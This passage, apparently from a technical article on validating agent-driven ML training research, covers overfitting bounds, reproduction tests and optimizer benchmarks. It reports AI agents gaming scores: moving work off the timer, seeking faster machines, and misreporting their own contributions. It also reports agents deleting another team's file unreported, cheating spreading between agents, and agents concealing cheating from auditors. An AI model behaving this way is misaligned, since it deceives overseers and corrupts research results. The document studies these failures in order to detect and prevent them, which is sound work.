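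The margin is so wide because the formula allows for 10¹⁶⁵ prompts, nearly all of them gibberish, while the compressor's outputs come from a much smaller set of technical abbreviations. A sharper bound would penalize each prompt by how improbable it is under a language model fixed in advance. If that model gave the tokens an average probability of about 1/20, each token would add 3.0 to the penalty instead of 11.5, and the margin would fall to roughly 10 points. Bertran and colleagues leave open how to build a suitable model for prompts like these, so the case for short prompts rests mainly on their experiments.

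They get much tighter margins by restricting what the explorer sees. In their one-bit variant of the Ladder, the explorer submits a model and learns only whether that model beat the best one so far. They allow 50 queries and stop after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. The other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 queries, so there are about 14 million possible histories.

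Someone could give the explorer each of those histories without consulting the validation data and write down the model it arrives at. The list of 14 million models is therefore fixed before anyone sees the sample, as Hoeffding's inequality requires. Bertran and colleagues divide the 5% failure probability equally among the seven improvements. With 5,000 examples, the margin for the first model is √(ln(280)/10,000), or 2.4 points, and the margin for the seventh is 4.7 points. Researchers must set the limits on queries and improvements in advance, because choosing them after seeing the results would invalidate the count.

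For classification, an inequality that uses the accuracy itself gives narrower margins. On CIFAR-10, where the explorer's last model scored about 94%, the margin shrinks from 4.7 points in each direction to 2.5 below and 2.0 above.

All these bounds hold only for losses between 0 and 1. Classification error stays in that range, but a language model's loss can exceed it. For example, the loss is 13.8 on a token to which the model gave a probability of one in a million. Capping the loss at 10 would restore the guarantee but make every margin ten times as large, so a margin of 1.9 percentage points (0.019) would become 0.19. Speedrun entrants compete over thousandths of a unit of loss. With the cap, a margin of 0.001 would take about 184 million independent tokens even for a single recipe chosen in advance, and neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent. Comparing two recipes on the same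 text needs less data, since passages that are hard for one are usually hard for the other, but bounds of this kind still cannot certify a typical speedrun improvement.

### What survived compression

Bertran and colleagues ran the experiments on eight datasets, with Claude Opus in every agent role. The explorer tried up to several hundred changes on each dataset. Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, the compressor wrote prompts limited to 64 and 32 tokens. A prompt passed if the explorer's validation result was no more than 5% better, in relative terms, than the reproducer's.

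| Task | Validation data | Models reproduced from 32 tokens | Margin for the last one-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, from census records | 50,000 | 4 of 4 | 1.2 points |
| Synthetic gene expression | 20,000 | 4 of 4 | 2.1 points |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 20,000 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 point |
| CIFAR-10 images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 | 2.5 points |
| ImageNet images | 25,000 | 5 of 7 | 2.0 points |
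| Image generation (CIFAR-100) | 5,000 | 5 of 5 | Not applicable |
| Predicting human preferences | 5,000 | 4 of 4 | Not applicable |
| Language modelling (WikiText-103) | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 | Not applicable |

Of the 41 models, 38 passed at 32 tokens and 38 passed at 64. The explorer's scores on holdout data, which it never saw, stayed close to its validation scores throughout.

The 5% allowance makes the pass rate less impressive. Reproducers with an empty prompt reached 91.1% on film reviews and 79.2% on census incomes, so they would have passed against the final models from the one-bit searches, which reached 94.3% and 81.9%. On gene expression they would have clearly failed, with 61.8% against 74.9%. The better evidence is that reproducers given prompts generally followed the explorer's scores closely as those scores improved, while those with empty prompts stayed near the score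 of the explorer's first model.

In the language-model experiment, the explorer built a 12-layer GPT with about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. The compressor summarized these choices in prompts ranging from 64 tokens down to 4, and five reproducers worked from each prompt. The longest prompt is written in shorthand, with "12L 768" for 12 layers of width 768 and "muon.1" for the Muon optimizer with a learning rate of 0.1. Performance held steady down to 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8, where the prompt no longer included the batch size, the relative width of one kind of layer, or a normalization step in the attention computation. Evidently, many of the 30 choices either mattered little or were ones a competent agent would make without being told.

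On all eight datasets, over three runs per condition, explorers given one-bit feedback matched or slightly exceeded the holdout results of explorers given full scores. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, within the calculated margins. Bertran and colleagues infer that agents mostly choose between approaches whose effects are large enough to detect from a yes-or-no answer.

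That inference applies better to the early part of a search than to the late part. Most of these searches began from weak starter code and made large gains. A speedrun agent starts from a tuned recipe and looks for improvements far smaller than 5%. At that scale, one bit carries less information, and a quirk of the validation text can more easily decide the outcome.

Claude may also have seen parts of the datasets during its own training, since they are mostly public, and neither restriction blocks this source of information. Empty and very short prompts produced poor results, which is evidence that the agents had not memorized finished recipes. Testing on data collected after Claude's training would settle the matter more directly.

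### Overfitting on purpose

If validation gains come from quirks of the sample, a short prompt should fail to reproduce them. To test this prediction, Bertran and colleagues made overfitting easy. They gave explorers the validation examples and told them that their sole objective was to maximize the validation score. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set, to 200 images for CIFAR-10 and 500 for ImageNet, and they mislabeled some of the data.

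The agents soon began training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers working from 128-token prompts then tried to match every checkpoint:

| | Reproducer fell short by more than 5% | Reproducer matched the explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 38 | 0 |
| Honest | 6 | 58 |

The reproduction test therefore flagged every overfitted checkpoint (100% sensitivity) and passed 58 of the 64 that weren't overfitted (91% specificity). In the six false alarms, the explorer's result was sound by the 10% standard, but the reproducer couldn't match it from the prompt.

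This confirms the prediction for an extreme case. An agent that trains on validation examples stores information in millions of weights, more than a 128-token prompt could hold. Overfitting through hundreds of small choices might show up only in a few finely tuned constants, which fit easily in a prompt. The counting argument limits how much an agent can gain from such constants, but the experiment didn't test whether compression would detect them.

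If fresh data is available, scoring the final recipe on it is simpler than compression, and the result also applies to the explorer's model. Compression is more useful when no fresh data is left. Even then, a successful reproduction gives a formal guarantee only for the reproducer's model and is indirect evidence about the explorer's.

### Small samples and many free settings

Ordinary tuning still overfits in some conditions. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed several large collections of tuning runs. They counted a run as overtuned if its final setting did worse on test data than a setting it had earlier ranked best, and they excluded runs in which tuning had barely improved test results. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, and it was usually mild when it occurred. But about 10% of the remaining runs ended with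 a setting worse than the default or the first one tried. The rates varied greatly between collections, and Schneider and colleagues are most concerned about small datasets.

Some apparent overfitting by agents has been noise in the scoring. Earlier studies had found that agents entering Kaggle contests did worse on test data when they searched for longer. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the decline with agents that split the data and scored themselves. A lucky split or a bug in the scoring code could then make a poor solution rank first. When the researchers used the same hidden evaluation set throughout the search, the agents' average standing rose from the 72nd percentile of human entrants after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. Without that set, it stayed near the 56th or 57th percentile.

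Hambardzumyan and colleagues also set aside a sample that the search never used, so they could separate noise from adaptive overfitting. Choosing the final solution on the reused sample worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched one. They caution that adaptive overfitting may still appear when agents have more compute.

The number of adjustable settings determines how many recipes a search can reach. A constant given to four digits, such as the 0.3825 in Prime Intellect's May recipe, has about 10,000 possible values and adds 9.2 to the logarithm in the union bound. With six such constants and 5,000 examples, the margin would be 7.7 points, compared with 1.9 for a recipe fixed in advance. The actual overfitting may be far smaller. Rounding the constants and rerunning the recipe would be an easy way to check whether the gain depends on their exact values.

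Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LLMs Improving LLMs*, a search for better ways to use a finished model. Their agent wrote controllers, programs that decide how many lines of reasoning a language model should pursue on a mathematics problem and when it should stop. The agent tended to give each controller up to ten free settings. With only five rounds of search, it drifted toward extreme thresholds that saved computation on AIME 2024, the competition problems used for the search. The researchers then required every controller to derive all its settings from one number, with larger values allowing more computation.

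| Controller | AIME 2024 (search) | AIME 2025 (unseen) | HMMT 2025 (unseen) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One free setting | 65.2% | 57.6% | 36.5% | 575,500 |
| Unrestricted settings | 60.7% | 54.4% | 31.9% | 93,300 |

Without the rule, average accuracy over the three benchmarks fell from 53.1% to 49.0%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, but accuracy dropped about as much on the search problems as on the unseen ones. If the controller had overfitted for accuracy, its accuracy on the search problems should have stayed high. The unrestricted controller also used about a sixth as many tokens, so the agent may have traded accuracy for lower token use. The experiment supports limiting the free settings in a short search, but it is weak evidence that the extra settings caused overfitting.

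### Fresh data from the same source

To rule out adaptive overfitting, a team can set aside a holdout sample before the search begins and score the original and final recipes on it once, with several seeds for each. If the team then resumes the search because the result was disappointing, that sample has become validation data too, and the next check needs a new holdout sample.

The holdout check and the bounds apply only to fresh data from the same source as the validation sample. They don't show whether an improvement will transfer to other text, larger models or longer training. A short description of a recipe also doesn't explain why the recipe works. The 16-token prompt was enough for another agent to rebuild the language model, partly because that agent already knew how people usually train such models. The prompt gave the batch size, for example, but no reason why that size was better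 than another.

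## What the score misses and how it can be gamed

A gain that holds up with new seeds and fresh validation text can still be misleading. The agent may have raised the score without improving the training, or the new recipe may produce a model that differs from the old one in ways the score doesn't measure. Extra runs won't reveal either problem, because the score will be about the same each time.

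### Gaming the CIFAR speedrun

The CIFAR speedrun is a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the least time on one Nvidia A100 GPU. In 2026 researchers gave the AI models Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access. The record was 1.98 seconds, and only Fable 5 beat it.

Fable 5's main idea was a real improvement. Its recipe trained first on images shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels, then on 28 × 28, and then on the full 32 × 32 for the rest of the run. Small images contain less information, so the schedule has to be slightly longer, but the early steps take much less compute. The trick is common in ImageNet speedruns, though no public CIFAR record had used it.

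The rest of the measured gain had little to do with training. Fable 5 moved some of the work, such as preparing altered copies of the training images, into an untimed setup phase. In some attempts it resubmitted equivalent programs to try to get a faster machine. It also added a pause that let the GPU cool before timing began.

During the search, Fable 5's measured improvement reached 22.0%. The researchers then removed the gaming from its best solution and ran it 200 times. The improvement was 7.6%, from 1.978 seconds to 1.828. On the same timer, the untimed setup would have cut the time to 1.766 seconds, and also picking fast machines could have cut it to 1.726. Together, the two tricks could have raised the apparent saving from 0.150 seconds to 0.252. Repeated runs would not have exposed the untimed setup, because it saves the same time on every seed.

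All three models tried to change what the timer measured, but Fable 5 did so most often. It often started doing this after it had declared its work finished and the software around it sent an automatic message to keep improving. In one attempt, it then spent about 60 rounds looking for fast machines.

The untimed data preparation was a less clear-cut case. In its notes, Fable 5 listed it as an ordinary speedup but reserved the word "genuine" for changes to the algorithm and low-level code. A contest could reasonably leave data preparation off the clock for everyone, but the old record's time included it, so the comparison was unfair.

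The agent's own account of a gain can also be wrong. In one final report, Fable 5 listed the compact network and the orthogonalized momentum as its own improvements, though both were in its starting recipe. It also gave its starting time as about 12 seconds, when that recipe had scored about 2.17.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

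The first four rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
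| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough to matter when choosing a model to run a search. But the scenarios are ordinary tasks, so the rates don't predict how often the same model would game a training score.

Even a low rate of gaming can ruin a search, because the search keeps whatever scores best. Suppose each of 700 candidate recipes independently has a 1% chance of exploiting a flaw in the score, and any recipe that does so scores higher than all those that don't. The chance that none of the 700 exploits a flaw is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.09%, so the search would almost certainly select one that does.

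Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). On its cybersecurity tasks, rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, the latter based on 475 runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The models did not always admit to cheating, and reading their written reasoning also missed some cases. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers suspect training and alignment methods contribute to cheating.

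### Protecting the score

The nanoGPT optimizer track counts steps instead of seconds, so a faster machine or an untimed setup phase doesn't improve the score. But an agent can still choose which runs to report, and that can be enough to pass a test based on averages without a real improvement.

A recipe whose true mean loss is exactly 3.28 should pass the eight-run test about once in a thousand tries. If an agent ran it 32 times and reported only the eight lowest losses, the recipe would pass more often than not. The lowest quarter of 32 normal draws averages about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. With seed noise of 0.0013, that is 0.0016 below 3.28, and the test requires only 0.0014.

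Prime Intellect's August harness prevents this kind of selection by using a fixed set of eight runs. The company had also seen agents stop runs far too early, so a single command now runs the training and logs the exact source code with all eight losses. The agent can read the dataset but not change it, and its only outside connection is to the service that runs the model.

These protections block different kinds of gaming. An agent that can't edit the scoring code can't give itself a better score, but it can still exploit anything the code fails to measure. Fixing the random seeds stops it from picking lucky ones. Logging the source code lets others see what produced a result and rerun it.

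Independent rescoring can reveal that a result depended on a favorable machine or selected runs, but it won't reveal a loophole in the scoring rule if the second scorer uses the same rule. The CIFAR researchers therefore also changed the measurement, counting setup time for every recipe and averaging over many machines of one type.

Cheating is hard to find by reading the logs. HackBench, a test that Meta released in October 2026, contains 169 logs of research agents. The cheating occurred naturally in 41 of them, and the researchers inserted it in the other 128. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that a log contains 264 commands on average, of which typically only one is the cheat. Claude Opus 5 was the best model at finding the cheating commands, with an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100. F1 combines the share of cheats that an auditor finds with the share of its accusations that are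 correct. If these two shares were equal, Opus 5 would miss about a third of the cheating commands, and about a third of its accusations would be false.

This weakens some reassuring evidence from August. Prime Intellect had a language model audit every run hourly, and stopped the audits after hundreds of reports showed no cheating. The agents may not have tried to cheat, or the harness may have given them few ways to do it, but the auditor may also have missed something.

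*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes whose use a program can detect, so it doesn't rely on an auditor. A team could do the same in a training search before trusting an agent with it. But an agent that leaves the planted loopholes alone might still use one that nobody knows about.

Cheating also spreads when agents read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on new problems, compared with 32% of those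 that had seen an empty record. Deleting a discovered cheat from the shared record and continuing with fresh copies of the agents therefore seems safer than marking the cheat as rejected.

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a similar problem in a contest, where agents copied submissions with unusually good scores and developed the same approach further, although the originals had broken the rules. The contest drew more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, at times hundreds in a day. A bot flagged suspicious ones for human review, and the organizers reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard themselves.

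The organizers also had to rule on a borderline method, in which a model keeps learning during the test. The model predicts a passage, receives its score, and only then trains on that passage before moving to the next. They allowed it because the model never trains on text it has yet to predict. But part of such an entry's gain comes from learning during the test, and that part would disappear if someone used the model with its weights fixed.

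### Equal scores, different models

Even if the score cannot be gamed, two recipes can reach the same loss and produce different models. Many settings of a neural network's weights give similarly low loss, and the optimizer influences which one training reaches. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers have focused too much on optimizers' speed and too little on this influence.

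Their main example concerns the preconditioner, a matrix P that multiplies the gradient before each step:

w ← w − ηPg

In Adam, P is diagonal, so the optimizer rescales each weight's gradient separately. Shampoo, an optimizer that SOAP builds on, also uses off-diagonal entries, which estimate how moving one weight changes the gradient of another. Pascanu and colleagues expect this to prevent wasted movement. The network should then store what it learns in fewer dimensions, and later training should disturb less of it.

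To test this, Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one after another, with the pixels scrambled differently in each. They tuned the optimizers SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately, then compared them from identical starting weights over ten seeds. They used the test error on each version to decide when to stop training on it. The Shampoo networks finished with the best average accuracy over all three versions, which Pascanu and colleagues attribute to less forgetting. The Shampoo networks' internal representations also occupied fewer dimensions, as predicted.

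In another experiment, a network was trained on the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass over each pair. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo, it kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate this difference.

These networks are tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. The results show that the choice of optimizer can affect how much a network forgets, but not that a language model trained with SOAP forgets less. The speedrun's score doesn't measure forgetting, because the contest ends when the loss reaches 3.28.

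A property that slows an optimizer down can also make it useful. If P multiplies each weight's gradient by the size of that weight, a weight of 0.001 moves a thousand times less than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights then tend to stay near zero, so researchers can delete many of them after training with little loss of accuracy. Pascanu and colleagues base this example on Power-propagation, an earlier method that got the same effect by rewriting the weights instead of changing the optimizer. A search that rewards only fast training would probably reject such an optimizer.

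### The trade-off between GSM8K and GPQA

Average scores can also hide large differences. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), agents designed recipes for post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into one that follows instructions. The system, SRO, chose recipes by their average performance on six benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions). The agents could not edit the scoring scripts, and the software kept test questions out of the training data.

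The results below are for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. AutoTrainess is a rival system that used the same agent model and computing time.

| Recipe | GSM8K | GPQA | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 12.7 | 14.1 | 7.0 |
| Chosen by SRO | 76.7 | 16.1 | 45.3 |
| Chosen by AutoTrainess | 73.8 | 30.8 | 45.1 |

The two recipes have almost the same average score but differ by nearly 15 points on GPQA. GPQA has 448 questions, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain that gap. Within SRO's own search, some recipes with strong GSM8K scores did much worse on GPQA than others, and the selected recipe did not have the best GPQA score. Some candidates also did very badly on a test of software tool use.

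Liu and colleagues could not isolate a cause because the recipes differed in several choices at once. Each GPQA question has four options, so a model that picked one at random every time would score about 25%. A score of 16.1% suggests that many responses did not give an answer in the required format. The low score may therefore reflect a failure to follow the format more than a loss of scientific knowledge, and the two problems need different fixes.

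### What wider checks can catch

Validation loss is an average over many kinds of text. Suppose 1% of the validation tokens are in a rare language, and a recipe raises the loss on them by 0.5 but lowers the loss on everything else by 0.015. The typical probability of the correct token in that language drops by about 40%, but the overall loss still falls by about 0.01, which would be a large gain in a speedrun. Reporting the loss separately for each kind of text would reveal the damage without any further training.

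Other differences appear only when someone changes the model after training. Quantization stores numbers at lower precision to save memory. With 16 evenly spaced levels from −1 to 1, neighbouring levels are 0.13 apart. If a single outlier of 10 widens the range to −10 to 10, the spacing grows to 1.33, and every number between −1 and 1 rounds to one of two values. If one optimizer produced such outliers and another didn't, two models with equal loss could perform very differently after quantization. Several Parameter Golf entrants quantized their weights to fit the size limit, so the contest's score reflected this damage. The optimizer speedrun measures loss without quantizing the model.

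A long list of checks will raise false alarms. If 20 independent checks each have a 5% chance of flagging a harmless change, at least one will do so 64% of the time. Training the old recipe with several random seeds first would show how much each result normally varies. If a team adds every check to the search's score, the agent could game or overfit those too. The team can instead keep some checks out of the search, as it does with holdout data, and use them only on the final recipe.

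No list of checks can be complete, because a language model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, and two models that agree on every tested input may differ on another. People also choose checks for the uses they have in mind. For example, a team that doesn't plan to train its model further after release may never think to measure how much the model forgets when trained on new material, even if its users go on to train it.

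## Comparison with a well-tuned baseline

A reported gain is the difference between the scores of two training recipes, so it can be large because the new recipe is good or because the old one was badly tuned. Even if the scores are measured correctly and the gain recurs with new seeds and on fresh text, a better learning rate might have improved the old recipe just as much.

This often happens when researchers add a change to an existing recipe and leave the hyperparameters (the settings people choose before training, such as the learning rate) unchanged. If the change alters how strongly a setting acts, the shared value may suit the new recipe better than the old one.

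Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, examined one such case, a new version of Muon in which weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. A run with this version applies about 73% as much total decay as it would with constant decay. When both versions used the same settings on a very small language model, the new one was better by 0.035 bits per byte. The version with constant decay would have needed 1.52 times as much compute to match it.

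Xin then tuned the learning rate and weight decay jointly for each version. In the shared setting, the product of learning rate and weight decay had been about 3.8 times the best value for the new version and 5.4 times that for constant decay. The new version decays less, so the excess had harmed it less. With each version at its best setting, the gap fell to 0.0026 bits per byte and the compute advantage to 1.03. The small remaining gain is probably real, since the new version did better on all four paired seeds, but more than 90% of the original gain came from poor tuning.

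Small tuning errors look large when researchers convert them into compute, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute, a small percentage change in loss corresponds to a percentage change in compute 1/α times as large. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of α as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute.

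### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison tunes both recipes about equally. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 settings each for AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two image tasks, then calculated what would have happened with fewer tries. With one setting picked at random, the average loss over a run would have been above the best available by 7.5% for AdamW and 13.7% for Muon. With ten settings, the gaps would have been 0.1% and 0.7%. Too little tuning would therefore have hurt Muon more here, so it doesn't always bias the comparison towards the newer optimizer. Equal numbers of tries are also only roughly fair, since one optimizer may have more settings to tune or start further from its best ones.

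Researchers should also compare recipes only after each has finished its learning-rate schedule, because much of the loss reduction comes near the end, as the learning rate falls toward zero. An AdamW run stopped at step 5,000 of a 10,000-step schedule is still training at a high learning rate, so it will look worse than it should against a rival that has completed a 5,000-step schedule. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times during the final learning-rate decay. *ArchSpace* (2026) likewise found that the ranking of training recipes changed as the learning rate fell.

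The same stopping rule has to apply to both recipes. In the CIFAR speedrun, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record, so the researchers gave them an older recipe to improve. The researchers had padded its schedule to 10.5 passes over the data, because the unpadded version sometimes missed 94% accuracy and the agents then wasted effort trying to fix that. Both agents had measured gains of about 23%. In every run, the agents cut the schedule to between 9.0 and 9.75 passes, and the researchers attribute most of the gain to this cut.

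If every pass takes the same amount of time, the shorter schedule saves only 7% to 14% of the time, so other edits or gaming may have contributed more than the researchers suggest. But cutting the padding mostly removed a safety margin that the researchers had added. A fairer baseline would use the shortest schedule on which the old recipe reliably passes the same accuracy test.

The result can also depend on whether optimizers are compared at equal data, equal steps or equal training time. With equal amounts of data, Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 of the paired runs by Akhtar and colleagues. With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW's average loss was 3% to 7% lower on language. Optimizer steps took 56% to 70% of Muon's training time on these small models, so faster code could change the result. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical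 Systems* (2025) found that Muon and SOAP reached a loss 18% lower than AdamW's in the same number of steps, but each pass over the data took 1.45 times as long with Muon and 1.72 times as long with SOAP. Ranganath's survey of optimizers, *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), recommends reporting peak memory and communication between machines as well as time.

### Claimed and measured speedups

Many papers on new optimizers have reported training language models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone made a common baseline in this research, taken from the published GPT-3 recipe, up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million weights.

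They compared eleven optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. For each optimizer, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data. They then identified the hyperparameters whose best values shifted with scale and retuned only those for six more combinations. For the largest model, they predicted the hyperparameters from formulas fitted to the smaller ones. The best values differed widely between optimizers. For example, Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW.

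To measure an optimizer's speedup over AdamW, the researchers fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data. They used the curve to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss, then divided that by the amount the other optimizer had used. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. SOAP's claimed speedup, also 1.4, was among the published claims closest to the measured values, and SOAP's developers had tuned AdamW separately.

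Muon, SOAP and similar optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, Muon averaged 67.0% accuracy on ten language benchmarks, compared with 67.2% for AdamW. Curves fitted to the results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

The decline may be partly due to poor tuning, this time of Muon. Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimizer on a model of 190 million weights and used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for larger models. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 1.4 billion weights. When they kept the settings constant as the models grew, the advantage quickly disappeared. With a scaling rule that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW on the largest model.

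Doubling or halving the chosen settings on the larger models gave no improvement, which is good evidence that the scaling rules worked. Wen and colleagues, in contrast, ran a full sweep only for AdamW when checking their predicted settings at 1.2 billion weights, so Muon's settings may have been further from optimal. The two studies also used different batch sizes, so tuning may not explain the whole disagreement.

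*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 benchmark, also suggests that weight decay is part of the problem. Muon with ordinary weight decay again gained about 10% at 1.2 billion weights. The gain rose to between 20% and 30% when the researchers replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a method that holds the overall size of each weight matrix and each update fixed. At 8 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so better tuning could explain some or all of the difference.

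Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) found in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Muon and SOAP still beat AdamW on much larger models, with up to 72 billion weights for Muon. This counts against the prediction that Muon would lose its advantage near 7 billion weights, though these models used only a fraction of their weights for each token and trained on very large batches. The researchers adjusted the learning rate so that the average update had the same size for each optimizer, instead of tuning it separately for each one. Qiu and colleagues consider this rule wrong for Muon. The results are therefore stronger evidence that Muon and SOAP beat AdamW than of how much they beat it by.

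Careful benchmarks can also disagree about which optimizer is best. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), two modified versions of AdamW, MARS and AdEMAMix, outperformed Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results mainly to batch size. The 2025 paper's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while theirs used at least 400,000. The two teams' learning rates for larger models also differed by a factor of two or more.

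Testing several model sizes helps only if the researchers retune at each one. In Xin's experiments, the method's advantage with untuned settings shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte as the model grew eightfold, while its advantage after tuning rose from 0.0036 to 0.0051. Someone looking only at the untuned results would have concluded that the method becomes less useful as models grow. The evidence that the tuned advantage increases with size is weak, however, because the two larger sizes had one seed per setting and the largest model used only 15 million weights per token.

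### An optimizer rewritten during the run

*Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced OPAL, in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 monitors a training run and rewrites the optimizer's code while the model trains. OPAL is intended for people who have a new model or dataset, no tuned training recipe, and enough computing time for only one serious run.

One test used Goldfish, a project that trains small language models for 350 languages with a standard recipe not tuned for each language. The table shows results for Amharic on held-out text, measured in bits per sentence, and lower is better.

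| Training method | Bits per sentence | Gain over the standard recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 83.48 | None |
| OPAL, starting from the standard recipe | 81.11 | 2.37 |
| Standard recipe with the best learning rate from a sweep | 80.89 | 2.59 |
| OPAL, starting from the swept recipe | 80.73 | 2.75 |

Tuning the learning rate alone gained 2.59 bits, or 109% of OPAL's original gain of 2.37. Starting from the tuned recipe, OPAL gained only another 0.16 bits, about 0.2%. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether a difference that small is more than seed noise.

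A sweep takes several training runs, while OPAL takes one but also requires running the agent. Getting 92% of a sweep's benefit is useful to someone who can do only one training run. But the Amharic result gives little reason to think that rewriting the optimizer does much more than correct a poor learning rate.

OPAL's other results lack this check. On LightningDiT, an image generator, OPAL improved FID, which measures how closely generated images resemble real ones, from 2.18 to 1.83 (lower is better). Bai and colleagues compared it with the official recipe, and they note that researchers in this field usually don't sweep optimizer settings. For Chinese, Thai and Kyrgyz, they compared OPAL with recipes from the nanoGPT optimizer track, adjusted for the new data but not tuned on it. A learning-rate sweep might have matched some of these gains too.

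Most settings appear to have had only one OPAL run, though the Chinese and Thai results are averages of three. Repeating such a result is harder than rerunning a fixed recipe, because the agent may write a different recipe each time. Researchers could test the recipe from the original run by saving every version of the code, along with the step at which the agent introduced it, and replaying the same sequence on new seeds. But if the agent had lowered the learning rate because the loss suddenly rose, the replay would lower it at the same step even if the loss was falling smoothly.

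To test OPAL itself, researchers would need to start a fresh agent for each seed. The results would then vary with both the agent's decisions and the training seed, so a reliable average would probably take more runs than for a fixed recipe. Comparing the fresh runs with the replays would also help. If a replay did just as well on new seeds, the agent's reactions to events during training would have added little, and other people could use the saved recipe without an agent.

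### Agents against classical hyperparameter search

An agent that makes hundreds of edits may tune the new recipe far more than anyone tuned the old one. To find out how much of the new recipe's gain comes from tuning alone, researchers can tune the old recipe with ordinary tuning software, using the same amount of compute.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on Karpathy's autoresearch task. Each method had 24 hours of GPU time, with five-minute trials and three repeats of the whole search. Most methods could adjust only 14 hyperparameters that a program had extracted from the training script, within ranges set by the researchers. One agent could edit any part of the script, as in the original autoresearch.

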